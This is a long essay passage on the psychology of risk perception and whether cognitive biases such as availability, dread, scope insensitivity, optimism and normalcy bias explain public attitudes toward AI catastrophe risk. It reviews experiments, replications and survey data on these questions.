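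Judging risk by recalling deaths among acquaintances is a form of availability, but it is much less worrying than judging it from headlines. The students' acquaintances were a fairly good guide to actual deaths. For the causes taken from Lichtenstein's study, the number of cases students remembered had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the number of deaths, where 1 would be a perfect match. Across his three datasets, Pachur found that people's estimates followed the deaths they knew of personally. After accounting for those deaths, he found no link between the estimates and media coverage.

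Risk judgments may also come from feelings. In *How Do People Judge Risks*, Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) compared how well feelings and recall predict these judgments. They asked people how many died from each cause, how risky it seemed, and how much it was worth paying to prevent a death from it. Recall predicted the answers best overall, but feelings mattered more for the questions about riskiness and money than for the one about the number of deaths. A frightening image of AI could therefore make someone more worried, or more supportive of regulation, while hardly changing their estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

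### Measuring dread

Psychologists study dread with a different method, the *psychometric paradigm*. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes an influential early study from 1978, in which Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics. These included whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, how well scientists understand it, and whether it kills people one at a time or many at once.

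Many of these ratings are correlated. Hazards that people see as catastrophic also tend to frighten them. *Factor analysis* is a statistical method that groups correlated ratings and replaces each group with a single score, called a factor. Researchers using it have repeatedly found a *dread* factor, an *unknown* factor, and a third factor for the number of people exposed. A hazard scores high on the dread factor if people see it as a dread risk, and high on the unknown factor if they see it as new and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both in the early American studies.

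*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* presents the Basel Risk Norms, in which people rated 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence, on nine of the usual characteristics. These ratings could test whether people perceive AI and nuclear power as similar risks, but some of the questions fit AI badly. One asks whether death from the risk is immediate or delayed, which is hard to answer for someone who is mainly worried about losing a job. Others may be thinking of extinction or of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, so the average rating may not describe any risk that people had in mind.

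The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg raised a more general objection. The factors explain differences between the average ratings of hazards very well, but they explain differences between people much less well. A small invented example shows how this can happen. Four people rate two hazards from 1 to 7:

| | Nuclear power: dread | Nuclear power: risk | Bicycles: dread | Bicycles: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
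| Ann and Ben | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Cara and Dan | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Dread can't explain why Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan disagree about the risk of nuclear power. Ann and Ben dread it more than Cara and Dan do, but consider it less risky. This disagreement doesn't show in the averages, where dread appears to explain perceived risk perfectly because nuclear power scores 6 on both and bicycles score 2 on both.

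Most arguments about AI are disagreements of this kind, in which one person is frightened and another is not. An average dread score for AI might help explain why the public worries more about AI than about bicycles, but it would not show that Hubinger and Pinker disagree because of dread. *Credible Threat* analyzed people's ratings of one hazard at a time, and the usual factors did not emerge clearly for either the coronavirus pandemic or climate change. For climate change, questions about how well people understood the risk grouped with questions about dread and morality.

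Some researchers now start from differences between people. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorts American adults into groups according to how they see AI's risks and benefits, and examines whether age, education, politics and other characteristics predict a person's group. It also notes that people who find one technology threatening tend to find others threatening. Fear of AI may therefore come less from images of AI than from a general wariness of technology.

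### Is dread an error?

In *Perception of Risk* (Science, 1987), Slovic reported that experts' ratings of a hazard's risk closely follow the number of people it kills each year. Lay people can also estimate annual deaths reasonably well if asked, but when they rate "risk" they also consider other things, such as whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe or threaten future generations. Slovic regarded these as legitimate concerns that experts' assessments usually leave out.

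Consent is an example. Suppose a mountaineer and a family living beside a chemical plant have the same chance of dying this year. The mountaineer chose the danger and can give up climbing, while the family may never have been asked. Someone can want stricter rules for the plant than for mountaineering without misjudging either risk. Similarly, a person who accepts Hubinger's estimate may object that AI companies are exposing everyone to a risk that few people agreed to take. Correcting that person's estimate would not remove the objection.

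Dread can still lead to mistakes. If dread makes someone think a hazard kills more people than it does, they have confused how bad it is with how common it is. Dread can also lead people to act against their own aims, as when someone who wants to arrive safely avoids flying and drives instead, which is more dangerous. And people can be wrong about whether a hazard has the features that make them dread it, as when drivers feel in control even though they can't control an oncoming drunk driver.

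Whether people will be able to control AI is one of the main points in dispute. If a person dreads AI because they believe nobody will be able to control future systems, that belief is about the technology and has to be tested by studying the technology.

### A hazard with no death rate

Lichtenstein and her colleagues ended their article by considering hazards with no adequate statistics, such as genetic engineering and nuclear waste. They wrote that they "suspect" the same biases operate there and may even be stronger. That was a reasonable guess in 1978, but their experiments did not test it, and the evidence for one of the two biases has since weakened.

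Their method also depends on the death statistics. Without them, the researchers would have known only that people gave fairly consistent answers and that causes with more news coverage received higher estimates. A perfectly informed public would produce the same results if newspapers covered each cause in proportion to the deaths it caused. The researchers could tell that the students were wrong only by comparing their estimates with the statistics, and nobody has such statistics for an AI catastrophe.

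In Lichtenstein's study, people overestimated deaths from causes that killed fewer than a certain number of people a year and underestimated deaths from causes that killed more. If this primary bias carried over to AI at all, people would overestimate the risk of extinction if it were tiny and might underestimate it if it were large. Using the bias to argue that people overestimate the risk therefore assumes that extinction through AI is unlikely. The point where overestimation gave way to underestimation also varied between groups, from about 800 deaths a year for students told about motor vehicle accidents to about 250 for those told instead that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year.

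The evidence on recall doesn't settle the question either. Nobody knows a victim of an AI takeover, so people who judge by the cases they know of should give low estimates, which would support PauseAI's diagnosis more than Pinker's. But people may not judge by recall when they have no cases to remember. In Hertwig's second study, which included many uncommon diseases, students' recall yielded a prediction for only 24% of the pairs, largely because many students knew nobody who had had either disease.

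Experimenters can still look for some errors without knowing the correct answer. The students told about the 50,000 motor vehicle deaths gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes than those told about electrocution, probably because they started from a larger number and did not adjust far enough. Researchers could run a similar test on AI by randomly assigning people to see an irrelevant high or low number before they estimate the chance of a catastrophe. If the two groups' average estimates clearly differed, at least one must be wrong, although the experiment couldn't show which.

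## Laboratory evidence on scale, optimism and the expectation of normality

Scope insensitivity has the best experimental support of the three biases that writers usually blame for public calm about AI. Psychologists have also studied optimism bias at length, but their usual methods can make unbiased people look optimistic. Normalcy bias has the weakest support because the idea comes from accounts of disasters and has no standard laboratory test.

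### The price of a bird

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Exxon faced claims for damage to nature, including places most Americans would never visit. Economists put a price on such damage by asking people in surveys how much they would pay to prevent it, a method called *contingent valuation*. Exxon hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to test the method. A member of the team says Exxon did not influence the studies, but the company stood to gain if the method failed.

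Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) surveyed shoppers in two malls for *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. They told the shoppers that migrating birds die in ponds of waste oil and asked how much they would pay to cover the ponds with nets. The three versions of the questionnaire differed only in how many birds the nets would save.

| Birds saved per year | Respondents | Average payment | Median payment | Average payment per bird |
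|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

Saving a hundred times as many birds raised the average payment by only 10%, and most of the team's tests found no reliable difference between the groups.

Nobody thinks the payment should have risen a hundredfold. People have limited money, and they may care less about each further bird once many are safe. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, cite a study of land for giant pandas in which people would pay $0.72 a hectare for the first five hectares and almost nothing for an extra hectare at 200. Economists measure such responses by *scope elasticity*, the percentage by which payment rises when the amount of the good rises by 1%. If the elasticity is constant:

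payment ratio = (quantity ratio)^elasticity

The bird payments give an elasticity of about 0.02, since 100^0.02 is about 1.1. Lopes and Kipperberg report that other economists have suggested 0.2 or 0.5 as the minimum adequate elasticity. At those elasticities, shoppers who would pay $80 for 2,000 birds would pay about $200 or $800 for 200,000. The actual $88 looks far too low by either standard, though economists have not agreed on one.

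The economist Richard Carson, who had led a survey for the state of Alaska valuing the damage from the same spill, disputed how much this shows. *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) points out that the questionnaires also described the birds saved as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so a shopper who attended to the percentages saw three small numbers. A few very large answers also distorted the averages. In data with the extremes trimmed, Carson found that payments did rise with the share of birds saved, though not steadily from one version to the next. He still conceded that the study probably counts as evidence of insensitivity, if one accepts a quick survey in a shopping mall.

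Carson's main reply was a list of more than 30 studies in which separate groups offered significantly different amounts for different quantities or programs. He also checked an earlier claim by Daniel Kahneman that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small part of the province. Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found a 50% difference.

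Some odd survey answers turned out to be sensible. People in one survey valued two successive rises in the level of California's Mono Lake but saw little benefit in a third, which would have toppled many of the rock towers that make the lake famous. In another, people offered less money to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve 75% of them, probably because they didn't believe anyone could save them all. Similarly, someone who doubts that any law could prevent human extinction from AI may support a law meant to prevent it less than one against AI fraud, while fully understanding that extinction is worse.

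A statistically significant difference in what people would pay can still be too small. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, argued that most studies don't let researchers judge whether the response was large enough, and found only three that did. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* that the 2012 paper had misread their study. Lopes and Kipperberg's survey in Norway asked what people would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes. Only the amounts for the smallest and largest spills, 1,086 and 1,869 kroner, differed reliably from each other.

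Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, reanalyzed 52 comparisons from earlier surveys, nine of them tests of scope. Between 26% and 73% of the comparisons they could test came out as expected, depending on how they used people's yes-or-no answers to estimate what they would pay. People can respond to scale, but the measured response varies with the survey and the analysis.

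### Killing 80% or killing everyone

Unlike the studies of birds and oil spills, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) concerns human extinction. The researchers asked 1,251 British people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked these in the expected order from best to worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying.

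The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised a version of this comparison, thought the step to extinction was the greater one because it would also prevent everything humanity might have become. He expected most people to disagree, and most participants did. The table shows how many chose the step to extinction, including in a repeat with 855 Americans.

| Version of the question | British | American |
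|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity has a long and wonderful future unless it goes extinct | 77% | 67% |

In a world of 8 billion people, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion, and extinction kills another 1.6 billion. Someone who counts deaths correctly and considers nothing else should therefore say that the first difference is greater, so the 23% is not evidence of scope insensitivity. Choosing the second difference requires giving weight to something else, such as the lives of people who would otherwise have been born. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss if happy people never come into existence, so the majority's answer may reflect a different value judgment.

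Some people also seem to have overlooked that humanity could recover from the loss of 80% of its people but would have no future after extinction. This follows from the outcomes they had already read, yet reminding them of it doubled the British share. People who change their answer for this reason seem to have made a mistake by their own standards. Schubert and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and note that people who did better on a test of careful thinking were more likely to choose the step to extinction. But the reminder included a request to consider the long term, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, and half of the British participants still weren't persuaded. The version with a wonderful future differs because it gave people new information that they had good reason to use.

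In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked one group of Americans about extinction alone, and 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% to become the top priority. In China, the figures were 15% and 40%.

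By PauseAI's arithmetic, a 5% chance of losing 8 billion people should count as much as 400 million certain deaths, so a threshold of 30% looks absurdly high. Coleman and colleagues tried to lower the threshold by first asking some participants about a risk to a city of one million people. Their median threshold for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%. Since one question about a city roughly halved the threshold, it probably didn't reflect a settled conviction. But these participants gave extinction about the same priority relative to other issues as everyone else did.

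In another experiment, people took a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. Most could then do the practice problems, but they did not give extinction a higher priority. Their median estimate of its likelihood was 5%, compared with 12% among people who had not taken the lesson. Ignorance of the arithmetic therefore does not seem to be the main reason extinction ranks low. Participants may not have known how to apply the lesson, or they may care more about relieving present suffering. Coleman and colleagues say they did not examine moral preferences closely enough to rule out the second explanation.

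### Optimism about oneself

The classic evidence for optimism bias is Neil Weinstein's *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980). Weinstein asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with those of their classmates. On average, they put their chance of developing a drinking problem 58% below their classmates' and their chance of owning a home 44% above. Any one student might have been right, but it seems a whole group could not be below its own average. In a second study, students became less optimistic, though still biased, after reading what others had written about their own prospects, which suggests they had partly forgotten that other people had advantages too.

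Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn challenged the method in *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events: A Cautionary Note* (2011). Suppose that 5 people out of 100 will get a disease, and everyone knows their own fate. The average risk is 5%, so 95 people say that their risk is below average. The group looks optimistic even though nobody has made a mistake.

The averages should still balance, because the other five are so far above 5%. The trouble is that the answer scale may not let them say so. The 95 healthy people have no risk, which is 100% below average. The other five are certain to fall ill, so their risk is 20 times the average, or 1,900% above it. If everyone can report this, the group's average is:

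(95 × −100 + 5 × 1,900) / 100 = 0

Weinstein's scale ended at five times the average, or 400% above it. With that limit, the average becomes:

(95 × −100 + 5 × 400) / 100 = −75

A perfectly informed group would therefore appear to put its risk 75% below average. Many later studies used a scale from −3 for "much less likely" to +3 for "much more likely", which distorts the average further. Small samples add to the problem, because if a researcher picks ten of these 100 people at random, there is a nearly 60% chance that all ten will be healthy.

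Real people have some information about their fates but don't know them for certain. Suppose 20 smokers each have a 17% risk of a disease and 80 nonsmokers each have a 2% risk, which again makes the average 5%. If the nonsmokers answer −2 and the smokers +3, the average answer is −1, even though everyone has judged their own position correctly.

Harris and Hahn's argument can be tested against real optimism by looking at rare good events. If the five people were going to win a prize instead of falling ill, the other 95 would correctly call their chances below average, and the group would look pessimistic. Optimistic people would instead rate their chances of good events above average, however rare the events. Harris and Hahn point to studies in which people did seem pessimistic about rare good events. These studies don't prove that Weinstein's students judged their prospects correctly, but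 they mean that his method cannot measure how much of the effect was bias.

### Good news and bad news

In *How Unrealistic Optimism Is Maintained in the Face of Reality* (2011), Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan asked 19 people in a brain scanner to estimate their chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, participants saw how often the misfortune happens to people like them, and later they estimated their chances again. They changed their estimates more when the news was better than they had expected than when it was worse. For example, after learning that the average was 30%, someone who had guessed 40% would typically change their estimate more than someone who had guessed 20%.

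In *A Pessimistic View of Optimistic Belief Updating* (2016), Punit Shah and colleagues, including Harris and Hahn, argued that this pattern can arise without optimism. One problem is that a person's own risk can differ from the average. A woman might think the average risk of a disease is 40% but put her own at 20% because her family is unusually healthy. If she then learns that the average is 30%, that is good news, and she might sensibly lower her own estimate to 15%. Researchers running the experiment would count it as bad news, because 30% is higher than her original 20%, and would treat her as having ignored a warning. Shah's team compared people's answers with those calculated using Bayes' rule and found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments.

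Neil Garrett and Sharot defended the effect in *Optimistic Update Bias Holds Firm* (2017). They said that Shah's experiments also had flaws, and that an optimistic bias appeared for good events once these flaws were corrected. In their own data, people followed Bayes' rule more closely after good news than after bad. They also objected that the assumptions in Shah's computer simulations did not match how participants answered.

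Jason Burton, working with Harris, Shah and Hahn, then ran the same kind of experiment with events that people regarded as neutral. *Optimism Where There Is None* (2022) reports three versions with 300 participants in total. People still appeared to update more in one direction than the other, although neither direction was good news. The results also varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways the researchers could not explain. People may still learn more readily from good news, but this kind of experiment is poor evidence for it because it also finds "optimism" about neutral events.

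### A risk that everyone shares

Even if Weinstein was right about his students, his results don't show that people are too optimistic about extinction. A smoker can believe that lung cancer happens to other smokers, but extinction would kill everyone alive at the time, so "average" is the only sensible answer to Weinstein's question. People may still underestimate the chance of extinction itself, but asking them to compare their risk with their classmates' can't measure that.

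Coleman and colleagues' results show little sign of such an error. The median estimate among Americans was 5%, close to the 6% a separate survey found among specialists in extinction risk. Both figures cover all causes of extinction. Lay estimates also depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. In an earlier study, only 3% of people expected humanity to die out within a century.

Optimism may make extinction seem worse. Schubert and colleagues found that more optimistic people judged extinction to be a greater evil, as did people who expected a better future, perhaps because they thought more would be lost.

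Optimism about oneself fits some other AI risks better. An accountant might agree that AI will replace most accountants but expect to keep her own job, or a man might think that only other people fall for cloned voices. Researchers could study these risks with Weinstein's method, but Harris and Hahn's objection would apply again, because some accountants really are harder to replace than others.

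### Where normalcy bias comes from

Haim Omer and Nahman Alon described normalcy bias in *The Continuity Principle* (1994), an article mainly about managing disasters and treating victims. Their definition also covered underestimating how much disruption a disaster will cause, and they paired the bias with an "abnormalcy bias", which is underestimating how well victims will cope. They did not measure how common either bias is.

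An official who withholds a warning for fear of mass panic shows something like abnormalcy bias. The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli studied panic from the 1950s onwards and concluded that people in disasters rarely flee in panic. They usually look for their families and help those around them. His work is evidence against the idea that the public panics at the first frightening report, but it does not support normalcy bias either, because someone who hears a warning and leaves calmly has neither panicked nor assumed that all is well.

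Studies of evacuation do describe delay. *Social Processes in Disaster* (1969) reports Thomas Drabek's interviews with families who had to leave their homes when Denver flooded in 1965. Many doubted the first warning they heard, then called relatives, looked for official confirmation or went to see the water. A family that spends half an hour checking a warning looks much like one that ignores it, and during a flood the delay may be just as deadly. But the family that checks will leave once it has good evidence, while one that ignores the warning may not.

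The closest thing to a laboratory test is an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students were filling in a questionnaire when smoke began to come through a vent. Of 24 students who were alone, 18 reported it. When two actors sat in the room and ignored the smoke, only 1 student out of 10 reported it. When three real participants sat together, someone reported it in 3 of 8 groups. If each member had independently been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, someone would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

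The students who stayed had found harmless explanations, such as steam or vapor from the air conditioning. Normalcy bias, a general tendency to expect normality, doesn't fully explain why they stayed, because it should also have kept the lone students in their seats, and three quarters of those students acted. The difference between the two groups came from the other people in the room. Each student seems to have taken the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong, without realizing that the others might be doing the same.

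Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued that a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, and that there will be no comparable signal for acting on AI. This explanation of public calm is testable and more precise than normalcy bias. If it is right, people should become more willing to act when they learn that others are privately worried, even if they learn nothing new about AI.

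### When is it reasonable to expect normality?

People learn from false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States that had recently had more false alarms, probably because residents had come to trust the warnings less. Although this mistrust led to deaths, it came from experience. A fixed habit of ignoring danger would not have varied with the number of false alarms.

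A person can correctly believe that a danger is unlikely and still make a bad decision about it. Suppose that 1 fire alarm in 100 is real, and that staying at your desk during a real fire carries a 10% chance of death. You would be right to think that an alarm is probably false, but most people would consider it unreasonable to take a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying (0.01 × 0.1) to avoid a ten-minute walk. Calling this normalcy bias implies that the belief is wrong, when the mistake is ignoring what is at stake.

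To demonstrate normalcy bias, an experimenter would have to show that people expect normality more than their evidence justifies. The experimenter could give participants a series of warnings from a source with a known record, such as 30% accuracy, and ask how likely the next warning was to be true. If participants kept answering 5%, their experience with the warnings would not justify their answer.

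Warnings about AI catastrophe have no such record. Someone who remembers the Y2K scare has some reason to expect that this alarm will pass too. The strength of that reason depends on whether AI resembles earlier technologies, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue it does, and an experiment on fire alarms could not show whether they are right.

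## From laboratory effects to the opinions of a population

Suppose an experimenter shows half the participants pictures of armed robots and the other half pictures of trees, and those who saw robots give a higher average estimate of the danger from AI. We would need much more evidence to conclude that frightening images explain why the public fears AI. Other researchers would have to find the same effect when they repeat the study. The effect would also have to occur in the people whose views we want to explain, and on the question they face outside the laboratory. It would have to last, too, because people form opinions about AI over months or years and talk to each other in the meantime.

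### Repeating the experiments

The *identifiable victim effect* is the tendency to give more help to a particular person than to anonymous victims. It could explain why people feel so little for the possible victims of an AI catastrophe, who are still anonymous. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported a well-known demonstration of the effect in 2007. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to replicate it, by Maier, Wong and Feldman, and records it as a failure. In that attempt, whether the victim was identifiable explained at most about 0.3% of the variation in people's responses.

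Maier's team also reanalyzed the 41 earlier results that Lee and Feeley had combined in 2016. Lee and Feeley had found a weak effect, a correlation of 0.05. After allowing for journals' preference for successful experiments, Maier's team estimated the correlation at 0.002. A Replication Index blog post, *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, objects that this kind of analysis pulls estimates towards zero, so a result near zero does not prove that there is no effect. The objection doesn't apply to the failed replication, which was a new experiment.

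Other classic results have held up. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky published *prospect theory*, an account of how people choose between gambles. One of its claims is that people give small probabilities too much weight, so that the difference between 1% and 2% matters more to them than the difference between 51% and 52%. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* reports how 4,098 people in 19 countries answered 17 of the original questions. With all the countries combined, 94% of the results replicated, although most effects were smaller than in 1979. A person who overweights small probabilities might react more strongly to a 1% chance of extinction than PauseAI's arithmetic requires. But the questions were about money, and they stated the probabilities, which nobody can do for AI.

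A real effect may also be much smaller than the published one. *Nudges* are small changes in how an organization presents a choice, such as a simpler letter, and governments adopted them partly because of research on biases. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials in academic journals with 126 government trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest government nudge teams in the United States. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the government trials.

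DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between the university and government trials, or about 5 of the 7.3 points, to selective publication, so most of the gap is not evidence that effects fade outside the university. Journals prefer statistically significant results, and a small trial of a weak nudge reaches significance only if luck makes the effect look large. Differences between the nudges account for most of the rest. In a working-paper version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) report that most forecasters overestimated the effects in the government trials, though people who ran nudges professionally predicted the results almost perfectly. Selective publication could have inflated the published effects of frightening images in the same way, but nobody can work out by how much from trials of letters and forms.

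### From the task to the real question

*The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) argues that people look overconfident in many experiments because the questions aren't chosen at random. For example, many people asked whether New York or Rome is further south wrongly choose Rome because it is warmer. Temperature is usually a good guide to latitude, but New York is one of the few cities where it misleads. When researchers asked about randomly selected cities instead, the overconfidence disappeared, and an analysis of 130 studies found the same for other subjects.

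He makes a similar objection to Tversky and Kahneman's experiment on the position of letters, because the five consonants they chose are unusual in appearing more often as the third letter of a word than as the first. Gigerenzer and his colleagues could not find a replication, so they ran the study with all the consonants and measured how many words people could think of and how quickly. Neither measure of availability predicted people's judgments, which roughly followed the true frequencies.

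Someone who expects AI to turn out like earlier technologies is also using a rule that has worked so far, and their reasoning is the same whether or not AI is an exception.

Gigerenzer uses the term *bias bias* for the tendency to see systematic errors where people have made only random errors or no verifiable error. His main example is the primary bias, in which people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. Random error can produce this pattern when causes are grouped by actual deaths, and it produces the opposite pattern when they are grouped by people's estimates. In the data from Hertwig and colleagues, causes that people estimated to kill 10 to 100 people a year actually killed about 50 to 500, so people seem to underestimate small risks.

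We know the public's estimate of AI risk but not the true risk, so we have to start from the estimate here too. If estimates of AI risk followed the same pattern as estimates of causes of death, a low public estimate would be more likely to be too low than too high.

Krueger and Funder (2004), in *Towards a balanced social psychology*, complain more broadly that social psychologists look for failures because failures seem informative and surprising. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an experimenter ordered people to give someone what they thought were electric shocks. In one of the two best-known versions, 63% obeyed, but the average across all 18 versions was 37.5%, and in some versions nobody obeyed. Krueger and Funder also object that psychologists have accused people of errors that contradict each other, much as writers on AI do with availability.

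Kruger and Savitsky (2004), two other social psychologists, reply that the charge has some truth but that the field is much less preoccupied with failure than Krueger and Funder suggest. Defenders of research on biases can also point to the 19-country replication, which shows that the results behind prospect theory were not flukes. The replication is a weaker answer to Gigerenzer, because his main complaint is that psychologists mistake sensible answers for errors.

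His example is a patient who asks a doctor about an operation. More patients agree to it if told that 90% are alive after five years than if told that 10% are dead. The two statements are logically equivalent, so many economists and psychologists call the difference in responses a bias. But in one set of experiments, 80–94% of speakers chose the survival wording when patients would do worse without surgery. A patient who hears that wording can reasonably take it as a recommendation. Likewise, someone who is more worried by "a 10% chance of extinction" than by "a 90% chance that we survive" may be responding to what the speaker chose to stress. An experimenter could check by telling participants that a coin toss had decided the wording. If the wording still affected them, they could not be treating it as advice.

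### Road deaths after September 11

Gigerenzer also finds little evidence that biases harm people's health, wealth or happiness. Yet he made the best-known estimate of how many people died because a whole population feared the wrong thing. Many Americans stopped flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006), he argued that some of them drove instead and died on the road.

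Air travel in October 2001 was 20% lower than a year earlier. Road travel had been growing by 0.9% a year, but it grew by about 3% over the next twelve months, and by 5.2% on rural interstate highways in the first three. In each of those twelve months, there were more fatal crashes than the average for 1996–2000. Gigerenzer counted 1,505 extra fatal crashes, with 1.06 deaths in each:

1,505 × 1.06 ≈ 1,595 deaths

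That is about six times the 256 people who died on the four planes. He emphasizes that it is an estimate, because a study of this kind can't rule out every other explanation.

The estimated number of extra deaths depends heavily on how many deaths we would have expected without the attacks. Gigerenzer's method gives about 336 extra deaths for the last three months of 2001. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan projected the trends from earlier in 2000 and 2001 and got 1,018 for the same months, according to the University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004). They agreed that deaths had risen but doubted that people had simply swapped planes for cars. Rural interstates are the obvious alternative to flying, but deaths there were only 1% higher than expected. Local roads accounted for 45% of the increase, and pedestrians and cyclists for more than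 their usual share.

*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a reply to an earlier article by Gigerenzer, objects that national totals can't show whether the people who died would otherwise have flown. Drawing conclusions about individuals from totals is called the *ecological fallacy*. Su and colleagues (2009) found that traffic deaths rose only in the Northeast, and suggested that stress had made people drive worse. State-by-state figures fit this explanation less well, because deaths also rose in much of the Midwest, and driving increased more in states with more highway per inhabitant. New airport security may also have led people to drive by making flying a nuisance.

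Fear probably contributed to the deaths, but nobody measured the drivers' dread, and the size of fear's contribution is uncertain. Fear had different consequences in Spain. After bombs on commuter trains killed about 200 people in Madrid in March 2004, people took fewer trains for two months, but road traffic and fatal crashes both fell. Gigerenzer suggests the reason is that Spain had less of a car culture and better public transport. Fear shows up in statistics only when people can act on it, and people who are afraid of AI have no equivalent of switching to the car.

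The American reaction also wore off, and after a year growth in road travel had dropped to 0.5%. If the pictures of September 11 changed how people travelled for only about a year, watching a film once is unlikely to explain a lasting fear of AI, unless something keeps renewing the effect.

### From the average to the person

Most experiments on biases compare averages, which don't show how many people were affected. If pictures of robots raise the average estimate of AI risk by 3 percentage points, they may have raised every participant's estimate by 3 points or a tenth of participants' estimates by 30. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* mentions an earlier test of nine supposedly irrational patterns of choice, in which most people showed the general effect but no individual showed all nine patterns.

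We can't say that a particular woman fears AI because of a bias unless we can measure how prone she is to it. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, tried to measure this for eight biases in 157 French students. One was the *sunk cost fallacy*, which is continuing with something because of the money or effort one has already put into it. The students' average score was far from the bias-free score. The gap was 2.76 times the standard deviation, a measure of how much their scores varied (an *effect size*, or d, of 2.76).

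But the students who gave in to sunk costs in one scenario often resisted them in the next. The reliability of their scores would be close to 1 if all the scenarios ranked the students in the same order, and researchers usually look for at least 0.70. It was 0.35 for these students and 0.08 for another group given new scenarios.

A bias can be strong on average even when individual scores on tests of it are unreliable. If everyone is about equally prone to it, the differences between their scores will be mostly noise. Like an average dread score, such a bias can't explain why one person is worried and another is not.

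Berthet got better scores for several biases after changing the tasks. But the biases were only weakly related, and the highest correlation between any two of the original eight was 0.22. *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015) also found weak consistency when 1,279 people did sets of 13 tasks. There seems to be no general trait of being biased, so we can't infer from one mistake that a person will make the others.

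In 2021, Berthet listed availability among the biases that still lacked a reliable test with several questions. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, a later review of 108 studies, found more encouraging results. When researchers reported the reliability of their scores, it was usually above 0.70, but many tests had only one question, so their reliability could not be checked.

The most direct test of a bias diagnosis would be to measure people's biases, ask the same people about AI, and see whether the answers go together. Nobody seems to have published such a study for the biases at issue here. Even if someone did, unreliable scores would hide part of any connection:

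observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of bias score × reliability of AI score)

Suppose the true correlation between a bias and worry about AI is 0.30, and the questions about AI have a reliability of 0.80. If the bias score is as unreliable as Berthet's first sunk cost score, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.16. In a small sample, they could easily conclude that there is no connection.

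### When errors cancel

The average of a population's guesses can be more accurate than its members' guesses. If 1,000 people guess independently, and each is typically wrong by 20 percentage points in a random direction, their average will typically be wrong by only about 0.6 points. But averaging more guesses doesn't reduce a bias that everyone shares.

Real errors usually fall somewhere in between, because people watch the same films and read the same news. If *s* is the typical error of one person, *r* the correlation between any two people's errors, and *n* the number of people:

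typical error of the average = s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

With a correlation of just 0.1, the average of the 1,000 guesses will typically be wrong by about 6 points, and asking a million people would hardly reduce that error.

Errors about small risks are also lopsided. If a risk is 1%, someone who says "fifty-fifty" because they have no idea overestimates it by 49 points, but no one can underestimate it by more than 1. A few such answers can therefore make a whole population look alarmed. The table shows how different errors affect the result when the right answer is 10%.

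| What 100 people say | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 50 say 5%, 50 say 15% | 10% | 10% |
| All say 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 90 say 10%, 10 say 50% | 14% | 10% |
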